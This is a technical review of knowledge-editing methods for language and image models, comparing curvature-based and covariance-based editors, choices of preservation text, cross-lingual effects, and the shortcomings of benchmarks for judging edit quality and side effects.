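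They also compared the K-FAC estimate with the actual KL divergence on the data the model should retain. The estimate was much too small, as one would expect after a full training run, but it rose and fell with the true divergence across settings. This suggests that K-FAC is more useful for ranking updates than for guaranteeing that the divergence stays below a limit ε.

### What the low-curvature directions hold

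If changing the weights along a direction barely affects the average prediction, the direction might be unused, or it might matter a great deal to a few inputs. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues investigated this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) by deleting such directions. They computed K-FAC for OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, from about 20 million tokens of its training text. In layers 23 to 25, they kept the directions that carried 60% of the curvature in two of the feed-forward matrices and removed the weights along all the others.

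The division is close to CrispEdit's on ZsRE, where the editor protects 70% of the curvature and writes into the remainder. The deletion had very uneven effects:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recitation of memorized training text | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Exact recitation of historical quotes | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 78.0% | 64.8% |
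| TriviaQA with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| BigBench-Hard (mostly reasoning) | 49.9% | 47.5% |
| Boolean expressions, from BigBench-Hard | 76.4% | 81.2% |

Recitation almost disappeared, and arithmetic and recall of facts suffered badly. Logical reasoning and the ability to find an answer in a given text mostly survived. Two tasks that involve calculating or counting account for more than half of the total decline on BigBench-Hard. In one GSM8K problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

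Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78% relative to the original model for the chief executives of companies, among the rarest kinds of facts, but hardly changed for the most common kinds, such as a country's largest city.

Merullo and colleagues attribute this to averaging curvature over data. A memorized passage has high curvature along some direction, because a small change in the weights destroys the exact wording, but other passages depend on other directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 on every input, and another has a curvature of 100 on one input in 100,000 and zero on the rest. Their average curvatures are 1 and 0.001, so the second direction looks almost flat, although a change along it would ruin the model's output on the one input that depends on it.

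The sample-size results for CrispEdit fit this account. Fifty texts are enough to find the directions that matter for nearly all text, including arithmetic word problems and instruction following, but not those that matter only for a particular company or village. The stable benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence that the edits preserve rare facts.

However, deleting weights is much more drastic than editing them. Merullo and colleagues removed everything the model had stored along these directions, while CrispEdit only adds to it, and they worked on different matrices in a different model. These differences may explain why arithmetic collapsed in their experiment but survived in CrispEdit's. The deletion also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect general damage. Such directions can also be found without curvature. Removing the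 smallest singular values of the weight matrices, which requires no data, suppressed recitation about as well in the 7B model.

The arithmetic results could mean that the model memorized many small sums, or that it uses a precise mechanism that only calculations need. Merullo and colleagues leave this open. The distinction matters little for editing the model, because the curvature penalty is low in both cases.

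Xiao and colleagues tested fact recall more directly by using CrispEdit to train models on 100,000 mathematics problems and then testing them on TriviaQA. Llama-2-7B scored 64.4% before training, 51.0% after training with CrispEdit and 44.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, so CrispEdit prevented only about a third of the drop. CurvDelta, which uses similar curvature estimates but keeps the update inside the permitted directions, scored 58.7%. Gemma-3-1B dropped much less with CrispEdit, from 35.7% to 34.0%. Low curvature evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will still recall facts, but recall doesn't always fall by much. Training on 100,000 problems changes a model far more than a few thousand edits would.

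### Differences between layers and samples

K-FAC could distort these findings, since it is least reliable for the smallest eigenvalues. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) removed that doubt for small networks in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* by computing the exact Fisher matrix of each layer. They trained an image classifier on 50,000 ordinary images and 500 images of random noise, whose random labels the network could only memorize.

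In the first layer, keeping only about the top 45 eigenvectors preserved nearly all the accuracy on ordinary images but reduced accuracy on the noise images to below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of images rose together as Bernstein and colleagues kept more eigenvectors, so no cutoff separated them. An edit to low-curvature directions could therefore damage mainly memorized content in one layer and all content alike in another. CrispEdit uses the same γ for every layer it edits.

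They found a similar split in a small transformer that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. With long training, the model memorized the rules it was trained on and got worse at new ones. Removing low-curvature directions from a feed-forward layer reversed about half of that decline but made the model worse at the memorized rules. Removing them from an attention layer of the same model only hurt performance.

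The results also depended on the sample used to compute the Fisher matrix. In another experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the training pictures wrong labels. When they computed the matrix from correctly labeled pictures only, the top directions of a late layer supported the real classification task more than the memorized errors. Including the mislabeled pictures made this separation much weaker, because some of the memorized content then counted as behavior to preserve. Similarly, a language model's rare facts should be better protected when the preservation set contains enough text that depends on them.

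## Moir: keeping the editor and changing the preservation text

Most of the editors so far take their preservation text from Wikipedia. Kwon and colleagues' method, Moir, keeps the editor as it is but replaces that text with text the model generates before it is edited. The text affects the covariance-based editors they study only through C, so MEMIT and AlphaEdit run as before with a different matrix.

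Kwon and colleagues started from the fact that, when C comes from Wikipedia, edited models lose arithmetic and programming long before they lose general knowledge. Encyclopedia articles contain little code and few worked calculations, so an edit can change the directions these tasks need with little penalty. Most developers don't publish the model's original training text, which would be the obvious replacement. Kwon and colleagues also argue that this text is out of date by the time anyone edits the model, because later training on instructions and preferred answers changes how the model writes and which directions its keys use.

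### Letting the model write

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw one token from the model's vocabulary, with every token equally likely.
2. Let the model continue from it for up to 256 tokens, sampling each token with the probability the model gives it.
3. Repeat until there are 100,000 texts, and keep them all.
4. Run the texts through the model, record the keys at the edited layers and average kkᵀ.

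This produces 17 to 25 million tokens, depending on the model, compared with about 55 million in the Wikipedia sample. Generating the text takes about two hours per model, and the same matrix can be used for all later edits.

The random token keeps the model from opening many texts the same way. When Kwon and colleagues gave OLMo-2-7B-Instruct only the marker that begins every text, more than 52% of its texts opened with the marker for the assistant's turn, and many went on to solve an imaginary math problem or refuse an imaginary request. When they added one random token, no single opening after it accounted for more than 0.66% of the texts. The printed samples include database queries, web pages, quiz questions, a passage of French and a report on a cycling race.

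They also tried longer random openings, using MEMIT on the same model. The preservation score is the harmonic mean of six benchmark scores and appears to be relative to the unedited model. It falls to nearly zero if any one of the six does.

| Opening | Preservation, 1,000 edits | 2,000 edits | 3,000 edits | 5,000 edits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker only | 0.932 | 0.710 | 0.492 | 0.041 | 0.544 |
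| One random token | 0.908 | 0.810 | 0.555 | 0.155 | 0.607 |
| Two | 0.930 | 0.735 | 0.571 | 0.077 | 0.578 |
| Three | 0.942 | 0.791 | 0.466 | 0.100 | 0.575 |
| Four | 0.931 | 0.801 | 0.511 | 0.019 | 0.565 |

Kwon and colleagues explain the result as a balance. A single odd token pushes the model off its usual opening, but it writes normally again within a word or two. Several random tokens in a row are almost always nonsense that did not appear in training, and they stay in the context and affect everything the model writes afterwards.

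The explanation is plausible, but the evidence that one token works better than two or three is weak. Using one token gave the lowest score after 1,000 edits, and much of its lead in the average comes from the runs of 5,000 edits, where every version had lost most of the model's abilities. The evidence against the bare start marker is stronger, because it had the lowest average for both edit quality and preservation.

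Kwon and colleagues measured how predictable each document is to the model, to check that the self-written text resembles what the model learned after its initial training. By this measure, the self-written texts were three to four times closer to the instruction and preference data than Wikipedia was. But the comparison reduces each document to one number. A model's own writing is predictable to it, and so is text it was recently trained on, so the two could match in predictability and still differ in subject.

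### How much of the gain comes from topics

OLMo-2 is the useful test case because its developers published its training text, so Kwon and colleagues could build C from the real mixture, which is 95.4% web pages, 2.1% code, 2.1% scientific papers, 0.6% mathematics and 0.1% Wikipedia. They also tried a second Wikipedia sample, from a curated collection called Dolma. The table shows results for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct after 2,000 MEMIT edits in one batch.

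| Source of C | Generalization | Specificity | MMLU | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | | | 59.2% | 39.0% | 77.3% |
| Wikipedia, usual sample | 44.3% | 48.1% | 52.7% | 14.0% | 35.2% |
| Wikipedia, from Dolma | 38.3% | 46.2% | 55.0% | 23.2% | 37.8% |
| Training mixture | 38.6% | 45.5% | 55.2% | 23.8% | 48.5% |
| Self-written text | 38.6% | 42.9% | 54.8% | 26.8% | 48.3% |

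Kwon and colleagues think the remaining damage under the Dolma sample confirms that Wikipedia's narrow range is the problem. For arithmetic, the scores support this. On GSM8K, the second Wikipedia sample recovers only 2.6 of the 13.3 points that the training mixture recovers. The test has over a thousand problems, so the gap is unlikely to be noise.

The programming scores don't support them. HumanEval has 164 problems, and the model gets one attempt at each. It solved 23 after editing with the usual Wikipedia sample, 38 with the Dolma sample and 39 with the training mixture. Swapping one set of encyclopedia articles for another gave almost all of the training mixture's improvement, without adding any code corpus. MMLU shows the same pattern. With self-written text the model solved 44 problems, but the difference from 38 could be due to chance.

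It is unclear why two Wikipedia samples give such different results. They may differ in cleaning, number of tokens or the average length of their key vectors. Longer keys make C larger, and at MEMIT's fixed strength of 15,000, a larger C means weaker edits. The drop in generalization from 44.3% to 38.3% fits this explanation, but the drop in specificity doesn't, since weaker edits should disturb neighboring facts less. Repeating the experiment with several samples from each source would show how much the scores vary by chance.

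It may seem odd that a mixture with so little mathematics protects arithmetic at all. Web pages contain some calculations, and a small share of the text can also go a long way. The matrix for a mixture is the weighted average of the matrices for its parts:

C = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + …

Suppose the keys' average squared component along some direction is 0.01 in ordinary prose and 10 in mathematical text. If 0.6% of the tokens are mathematical, the average rises to about 0.07, so MEMIT's penalty for using that direction becomes seven times higher. The average also crosses AlphaEdit's usual threshold of 0.02, so AlphaEdit can no longer use the direction. The same addition would hardly matter along a direction where the average in prose is already large.

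Better preservation text delayed the damage to OLMo-2 but did not prevent it. After 1,000 edits, Wikipedia gave the best HumanEval score of the three main sources, at 34.1%. After 5,000 edits, the GSM8K score was 0.9% with Wikipedia, 3.0% with self-written text and 5.1% with the training mixture. Self-written text and the mixture are about equal on these scores, although Kwon and colleagues write that self-written text frequently beats the mixture. Matching the mixture is still useful, because anyone with the weights can produce self-written text.

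### Twenty thousand edits to Qwen3-8B

The largest difference comes from AlphaEdit on Qwen3-8B. After 20,000 edits in one batch, the model solved 79.9% of GSM8K problems when the preservation text was self-written and 10.9% when it was from Wikipedia. The unedited model solved 88.2%.

Comparing them at twenty thousand edits is misleading, though, because most of the edits had failed. Efficacy with Wikipedia was only 38.8%. Efficacy here is the share of the new answer's tokens that the model ranks first, so a partly correct answer gets partial credit. The smaller batches give a more informative comparison.

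| Batch | Source of C | Efficacy | Specificity | MMLU | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Wikipedia | 80.9% | 63.1% | 53.4% | 7.3% | 12.4% |
| 5,000 | Self-written | 72.8% | 62.5% | 65.3% | 37.2% | 74.6% |
| 10,000 | Wikipedia | 62.0% | 59.1% | 48.9% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | Self-written | 47.4% | 61.9% | 66.1% | 50.0% | 75.9% |

With self-written text, the larger batch harmed programming less than the smaller one, probably because more edits competed for the same directions and each achieved less of its intended change.

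Self-written text lowers efficacy here, by eight points at 5,000 edits and almost fifteen at 10,000. A rough count suggests that weaker edits are not the only reason it preserves arithmetic. The model edited with self-written text took in about 4,700 new facts (47.4% of 10,000 edits) and still solved 75.9% of the arithmetic problems, while the model edited with Wikipedia text took in about 4,000 (80.9% of 5,000) and solved 12.4%.

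Changing the text can also change how many directions AlphaEdit blocks, because the number above a fixed threshold depends on the text. Some of the benefit may therefore come from blocking more directions and some from blocking better ones. An experiment that blocked the same number of directions for both texts would separate these effects.

Qwen3 is also the only one of the three models on which AlphaEdit needed self-written text. After the same 20,000 edits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 71.8% on GSM8K with Wikipedia and 71.6% with self-written text. OLMo-2 scored 74.5% and 75.5%. Most of these edits also failed, with efficacy at 38.6% on Llama and 24.9% on OLMo-2 when Wikipedia was used.

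With MEMIT, the choice of preservation text mattered for Llama too. After 2,000 edits in one batch, Llama scored 4.0% on GSM8K with Wikipedia text and 37.5% with self-written text. Efficacy was also slightly higher with self-written text. With either text, Llama had lost its ability to do arithmetic by 5,000 edits.

### The cost to neighboring facts

Kwon and colleagues say that self-written text improves edit quality on average, and that the improvement comes from extending protection to new abilities, "not from redistributing it". Their results for sequential editing suggest that some redistribution occurs. These are the scores after 5,000 sequential AlphaEdit edits.

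| Model | Source of C | Efficacy | Specificity | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | Wikipedia | 72.5% | 60.5% | 73.9% |
| | Self-written | 85.2% | 45.1% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Wikipedia | 82.9% | 53.6% | 66.4% |
| | Self-written | 78.4% | 43.3% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Wikipedia | 81.4% | 57.3% | 0.2% |
| | Self-written | 85.3% | 36.9% | 56.5% |

Specificity fell by 10 to 20 points on every model. Stronger edits could explain the drop on OLMo-2 and Qwen3, where efficacy rose, but not on Llama, where efficacy also fell. The paper's combined edit score hides the loss on OLMo-2 and Qwen3 because it also includes efficacy and generalization, which improved.

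A likely reason is that C is an average over tokens, so if more of the text is code, less of it is about people, towns and companies. Wikipedia is full of such names, and CounterFact tests specificity on subjects like these. A preservation set with fewer names protects them less. For Qwen3 the trade is clearly worthwhile, because a model that can't do arithmetic is of little use. For the other two models, AlphaEdit with Wikipedia had already kept arithmetic nearly intact, and an engineer who cares about facts might reasonably stay with it.

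The tradeoff was better for MEMIT on Qwen3. After 5,000 sequential edits, using self-written text instead of Wikipedia lowered efficacy from 94.3% to 91.2% but raised GSM8K from 74.1% to 86.3% and HumanEval from 35.3% to 58.5%. The GSM8K and HumanEval scores with self-written text are close to the unedited model's.

### What self-written text leaves out

Kwon and colleagues tested two editors on instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They leave open how the method would do on models that are ten times larger or that lack instruction training. They also warn that heavy training on human preferences can narrow a model's writing so much that rare or specialized abilities hardly appear in it. They don't claim that self-written text is the best choice, since a well-chosen external mixture might close part of the gap to Wikipedia.

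No text runs past 256 new tokens, so C also lacks keys from the middle of long documents or conversations. Finding a detail in a forty-page contract may use directions that never come up in a short text. Much of the text that models process is also text they would seldom generate, such as misspelled questions, scanned forms or attempts to trick them, so self-written text represents their outputs better than their inputs.

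Text generated by the model is also likely to miss rare facts, because the model writes about a subject roughly as often as the probability it assigns to that subject. If a village appears in one of every million generated texts, a sample of 100,000 will probably not mention it. Rare facts were also easy to miss in the experiments by Merullo and colleagues, because their average curvature was low.

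Refusals of unsafe requests may be underrepresented too. Kwon and colleagues print thirty texts that the model wrote from the start marker and thirty from random tokens. They label five of the first group as refusals and none of the second. These samples were selected, so they are only weak evidence. But a random token rarely leads to a dangerous request, and without one the model has nothing to refuse. None of the six benchmarks would detect a loss of refusal behavior.

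Filling a gap like this takes little computation. The matrix for a mixture of texts is a weighted average of the matrices for its parts, so one can compute a separate matrix from a few thousand refusals or long documents and add it to the existing one with any weight. Someone then has to decide how much weight to give each matrix by judging which abilities matter, and self-generation was partly meant to avoid that judgment.

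### Keys in other languages

The Wikipedia sample is in English, and so is much of what these models write. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compared C across languages in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*. They used a translation model to convert 1,134 English Wikipedia documents, about 400,000 tokens, into German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, then computed a separate matrix from each of the five versions. Since all five have the same content, any difference between the matrices comes from the language or the translation, not the topics.

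The matrices for Hindi and Urdu differed most from the English one, and the German matrix differed least. Verma and colleagues also compared the subspaces that each language uses least, which are spanned by the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. In Llama-3.1-8B, the angle between the English subspace and those of the distant languages was more than 75 degrees, so they were nearly orthogonal.

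This matters for side effects because an editor whose C comes from English text makes its largest changes where English text is least active. If the covariance and Fisher matrices in the earlier two-input example were instead the matrices for English and Hindi text, the covariance edit's penalty would be 0.99 in English and 98 in Hindi, and testing only in English would reveal almost no disturbance.

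Real models are unlikely to be that extreme, but we can't tell from the angles alone how close they come. Two small subspaces chosen at random in a space of 14,336 dimensions would also be nearly orthogonal. Sampling error may explain some of the differences too, since 400,000 tokens provide only about 28 keys per dimension. The consistent order, with German closest to English, suggests that the differences aren't all noise. But Hindi may also hardly use the directions that English hardly uses.

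Verma and colleagues instead asked whether an edit made in English also takes effect in other languages. They measured how much of the change at an English subject's key reaches the key for the same subject in translation, which is the leakage fraction from the section on regularizers. With ROME at layer 20, this fraction was 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese, 0.03 for Hindi and 0.02 for Urdu. When they used AlphaEdit to write English CounterFact edits into Llama-3.1-8B, the new answer scored higher than the old one in 97% of cases in English, 90% in German and 54% to 59% in the other three languages.

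These are failures if the update is meant to apply everywhere, but the low leakage is mildly reassuring about collateral change, because an edit that hardly reaches the Hindi name of its own subject probably doesn't reach many other Hindi names either. Batches are less reassuring, since in MEMIT batches of 50, the combined change reaching a Hindi or Urdu key from the other 49 facts was 8 to 20 times as large as the change from the matching fact. For German, it was 4 to 5 times as large.

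Key geometry only partly explains the failed transfer. Verma and colleagues trained the model further to bring its internal vectors for different languages closer together. This raised the leakage fraction for Hindi from 0.03 to 0.62, but ROME's success rate in Hindi stayed at about 50%. A Hindi edit needs a change at the layer's output that mostly points in a different direction from the change an English edit supplies.

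Verma and colleagues didn't test whether English edits harm a model's Hindi grammar or its knowledge of other facts in Hindi, and they leave such side effects to future work. Their results give a reason to expect that an English preservation set protects Hindi poorly. One could test this by making the same few thousand edits with an English C and with a multilingual C, then running Hindi benchmarks on both models.

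### An explicit list of concepts

Editors of image generators have a more direct way to say what should stay the same. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit the matrices that carry information from the text prompt into the image. Their method, UCE, can erase an artist's style by making the artist's name produce the output for "art". It can also change the balance of men and women in pictures of a profession, or suppress nudity. The user supplies a list E of concepts to edit and a list P of concepts to preserve, and UCE minimizes

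Σ_E ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σ_P ‖Wcⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²,

where each c is the vector that represents a concept's name and vᵢ is the wanted output. The second sum equals tr(ΔCΔᵀ), with C now the sum of cⱼcⱼᵀ over the preserved concepts. This is MEMIT's metric with a written list in place of a text sample. Gandikota and colleagues point out that MEMIT is a special case of their formula, as is an earlier image editor with an isotropic penalty.

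Anyone can read such a list and point out what is missing, which is hard to do with a matrix computed from 55 million tokens. But the list protects an unlisted concept only to the extent that its vector overlaps with those of listed concepts.

Gandikota and colleagues tested this by erasing some of 1,000 artists while listing all the others for preservation. They generated pictures for 30,000 captions of everyday scenes, which weren't on the list. With 100 artists erased, the pictures matched their captions almost as well as before, scoring 30.1 compared with 31.3. With 500 erased, the score fell to 21.1 and the pictures looked far less like real photographs. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. Another possible reason is that each edit slightly changes what the list leaves out, and these changes add up over 500 edits.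 *SPEED* (2025) likewise argues that errors accumulate as more concepts are erased.

Later tests measured preservation on concepts closer to the erased one. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) used five methods to erase concepts from the image generator Stable Diffusion, then requested related concepts, such as a tiger after erasing "cat". UCE preserved these best. An image classifier recognized visually similar concepts in 82.7% of UCE's pictures, compared with 85.0% before editing and 64% to 66% for the other methods. UCE also erased the least, since the classifier still recognized the erased concept 41.8% of the time. Recognizable pictures weren't always good. After "cat" was erased, a score for freedom from visual defects fell from 87.7 to 72.4 on related animals, and the 11 people who compared pictures from before and after UCE edits generally preferred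 the originals.

Lengthening the list only partly helped. Amara and colleagues found that adding unrelated concepts such as a house or a boat didn't remove the defects. Adding tigers and panthers improved the pictures of similar animals, but as the list grew, cats began to reappear. This conflict is unavoidable under the formula if the vector for "cat" is nearly a weighted sum of the vectors for preserved animals.

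Choosing what to list is also harder than it looks. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing "red car" can alter pictures of a red bus, which the usual scores miss. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), erasing the English springer, a breed of dog, mainly harmed closely related concepts. But it also harmed pictures of oboes and of bell cotes, the small shelters for bells on church roofs, which a list of concepts similar to the dog would not have included. The model already drew both poorly, and erasing almost anything made them worse.

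## Which changes the tests of edited models miss

If an edit erases the English springer and an evaluator then looks only at pictures of dogs, they won't find out that pictures of oboes got worse. The test prompts limit which side effects can show up, much as the preservation text limits which ones the editor avoids. For small edits, we can compare the two directly, because each defines a quadratic penalty on the edit.

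### The test suite as a second metric

For a layer with one output, Δ is a single row. The editor's penalty is ΔAΔᵀ, and the tests detect a change of ΔBΔᵀ. If the tests measure how far the layer's output moves, B is the average of xxᵀ over the test inputs x. If they measure KL divergence, B is the Fisher information on those inputs.

The worst case for the editor is the edit with the most visible change per unit of cost. To find it, maximize ΔBΔᵀ while holding ΔAΔᵀ at 1. At the maximum, the two gradients must be parallel, so

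ΔB = μΔA

for some number μ. Multiplying both sides by Δᵀ gives ΔBΔᵀ = μ, so the largest possible μ is the answer. Mathematicians call these numbers the generalized eigenvalues of B relative to A.

In the two-input example, suppose the editor uses A = diag(100, 1) and the evaluator uses B = diag(1, 100). The eigenvalues are 0.01, for changes along the first coordinate, and 100, for changes along the second. The edit (0, 1) produces a change of 1 as measured by A and 100 as measured by B. The covariance edit from that example, about (0.01, 0.99), has a ratio of 99, close to the worst case of 100.

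The same comparison appears in inverse problems. *Optimal low-rank approximations of Bayesian linear inverse problems* (2014) uses the generalized eigenvalues of two matrices, one for how strongly the data constrain the unknown and one for how strongly the prior does. *An approximate empirical Bayesian method for large-scale linear-Gaussian inverse problems* (2017) uses such eigenvalues to compute the Förstner distance between two matrices, which is the square root of the sum of the eigenvalues' squared logarithms. *Model Reduction of Linear Dynamical Systems via Balancing for Bayesian Inference* (2021) describes this distance as the natural metric for positive-definite matrices.

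For weight edits, this works better than comparing the matrices entry by entry. The matrices diag(100, 1) and diag(100, 0.01) differ in only one entry, by 0.99, which is less than 1% of the largest entry. But an editor using the first matrix would make its biggest changes along the second coordinate, where tests described by the second matrix are a hundred times less sensitive than those described by the first.

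Small test suites miss some weight changes completely. Two hundred questions of 20 tokens each supply at most 4,000 keys. In a LLaMA-3-8B layer with 14,336 inputs, at least 10,336 directions therefore have an eigenvalue of zero, and a change confined to them doesn't alter the layer's output on any of the questions.

The opposite problem arises when B resembles A. Suppose all the eigenvalues lie between μ₁ and μ₂, with μ₁ above zero. Let Δ be the editor's choice and Δ* the exact edit that would do best on the tests. Then

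ΔBΔᵀ ≤ μ₂ΔAΔᵀ ≤ μ₂Δ*AΔ*ᵀ ≤ (μ₂/μ₁)Δ*BΔ*ᵀ.

The middle step holds because Δ minimizes the editor's objective over all exact edits. If the eigenvalues lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the visible change is at most 22% above the lowest that any exact edit could achieve, so the edit is almost guaranteed to pass, whatever it changes outside the test.

For instance, suppose the layer also has a third input that the preservation text and the tests both hardly use, so that A = B = diag(100, 1, 0.01). For the key (1, 1, 1), the exact edit that minimizes the editor's objective puts 99% of its change on the third input. The objective and the change the tests measure are both about 0.01, yet the layer's output on the input (0, 0, 3) moves by 2.97, almost three times the requested change.

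### Specificity prompts stay close to the edits

Kwon and colleagues point out that specificity prompts come from the same distribution as the edits, so they can't reveal a collapse in other abilities. They cite one study in which editing code-specialized models reduced the share of their programs that were syntactically valid by up to 86 percentage points.

Specificity scores give little information about an edited model's other skills, as the results that Ikram and colleagues report for 3,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct show. LoRA, one of the methods in their table, trains a small low-rank addition to the weights.

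| Editor | Specificity | GSM8K (arithmetic) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.1 | 37.5 | 32.9 |
| CrispEdit | 55.2 | 76.5 | 67.5 |
| MEMIT | 49.4 | 0.0 | 18.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 47.9 | 18.0 | 22.7 |
| LocBF-FT | 44.6 | 74.0 | 65.0 |
| LoRA | 42.9 | 71.0 | 68.8 |

AlphaEdit has the best specificity of the edited models, but its model lost about half of its arithmetic ability. The model edited with MEMIT couldn't solve a single arithmetic problem, yet its specificity of 49.4, roughly what guessing would give, still ranks above LocBF-FT and LoRA. Those two score lower because their models more often prefer the new answer for neighboring subjects, which is real damage of a different kind.

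Specificity prompts can also miss damage to neighboring facts. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues noticed this early, in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023). After they used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre was enough to make the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call such edits "loud facts".

Ordinary specificity prompts don't mention the edited subject, so a loud fact stays hidden. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore built CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement in front of each prompt. One prompt reads "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". These are the results for single edits to GPT-J:

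| Editor | Specificity, CounterFact | Specificity, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model also lost 20 points, perhaps because models tend to repeat an answer that has just appeared in the prompt. ROME and MEMIT lost more than 40 points. MEMIT was the best editor on the original prompts, but constrained fine-tuning was the best on the new ones.

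*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) found the same weakness in a test with 1,683 facts. When the edited subject appeared in the context, edited GPT-J models wrongly gave the new answer in more than half the cases. In one task, after ROME edits, the new answer had an average probability of 48.4%, and the correct one had 3.3%. The paper traces the errors to later tokens paying too much attention to the edited subject.

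The layer-level metrics in MEMIT, RoSE and AlphaEdit don't penalize this side effect, because it starts at a word where the layer's output is supposed to change.

### Scoring with part of the answer supplied

Many papers measure efficacy by teacher forcing, which checks whether the model predicts each token of the correct answer when given the correct tokens before it. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues give the example of asking who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The correct answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". The edited model wrongly predicts "Beyoncé" as the first word, but the test then supplies "BC", and the model correctly predicts "Jean". It gets three of the five words right. When the same model has to generate the whole answer without being given the correct words, it answers "Beyoncé is the writer".

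To measure the effect, they built QAEdit, a collection of 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering benchmarks. They edited Llama-2-7B-chat one question at a time with six methods, using only questions it had answered wrongly. The average success rate was 96.8% with teacher forcing and 38.5% under their own protocol, WILD ("Without Intervention, Live Decoding").

WILD changes the usual test in four ways. It puts an instruction before the question, lets the model continue from its own output, ends the answer at a natural stopping point instead of at the length of the correct answer, and has another language model grade the result. The table shows the effect of each change in experiments with 3,000 QAEdit questions on Llama-3-8B. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

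| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, bare question | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Another model grades the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Answer runs to a natural stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The last step lowers scores the most, by 17 to 23 points. The edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

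It isn't clear how much of this is damage from the edit. Llama-3-8B without chat training may not stop after a short answer even before editing, and most editing methods optimize only the answer, not the point where it should end. Measuring how often the unedited model runs on after questions it already answers correctly would help separate these causes.

Tests with teacher forcing can also rank editing methods in the wrong order. Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with each method. With teacher forcing, plain fine-tuning, LocBF-FT and CrispEdit all scored 99.1, while AlphaEdit scored 86.7. Under WILD, with only the question as the prompt, AlphaEdit came second, behind CrispEdit and well ahead of plain fine-tuning and LocBF-FT.

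Specificity scores have the same weakness. Yang, Sun and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit edits to Llama-3-8B one after another. When the edits were made by fine-tuning, the model answered 12.7% of unrelated questions correctly under the usual scoring, but only 0.4% under realistic scoring, where it had to write the answers itself. GRACE, which stores edits in an external module, kept 100% on unrelated questions but answered only 2.2% of the edited ones correctly under realistic scoring, which shows that a method can easily get a perfect specificity score if its edits rarely take effect.

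### Probabilities that shift below the top answer

Suppose a model gives the correct one of two answers a probability of 0.95, and an edit lowers it to 0.55. The correct answer is still more likely, so a top-answer score doesn't change. But if the model samples its answers, it now gets the question wrong 45% of the time instead of 5%. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions is 0.41.

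With top-answer scoring, B is zero wherever one answer is clearly the most probable, because a small enough change doesn't affect the score. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added a KL score to their benchmark in 2023. It compares the edited model's whole next-token distribution with the original model's, so it also detects when related words such as "Vatican" become more probable after the Louvre edit. When they put the edited statement before the prompts for GPT-J, the divergence grew about elevenfold for MEMIT and fivefold for ROME, but only 1.6-fold for constrained fine-tuning.

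In a larger-scale study, *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues used MEMIT to write 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch, and varied the regularization strength by a factor of 10,000. Specificity in the table follows the original two-answer rule. The last column shows how often the edited and unedited models agree on the most likely next token.

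| Strength λ | Specificity | KL divergence | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 0.127 | 86.5% |
| 15,000 (usual) | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% |
| 1,500 | 87.2% | 0.539 | 74.3% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% |

Specificity changed by only 2.6 points over the whole range of strengths. At the usual strength, it was 1.6 points below the unedited model's score, even though the most likely next token had changed on almost a quarter of the prompts.

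At the strongest setting, however, a single layer would make only about 1% of the wanted change for an average Wikipedia key. A fair comparison between editors therefore has to hold efficacy roughly constant.

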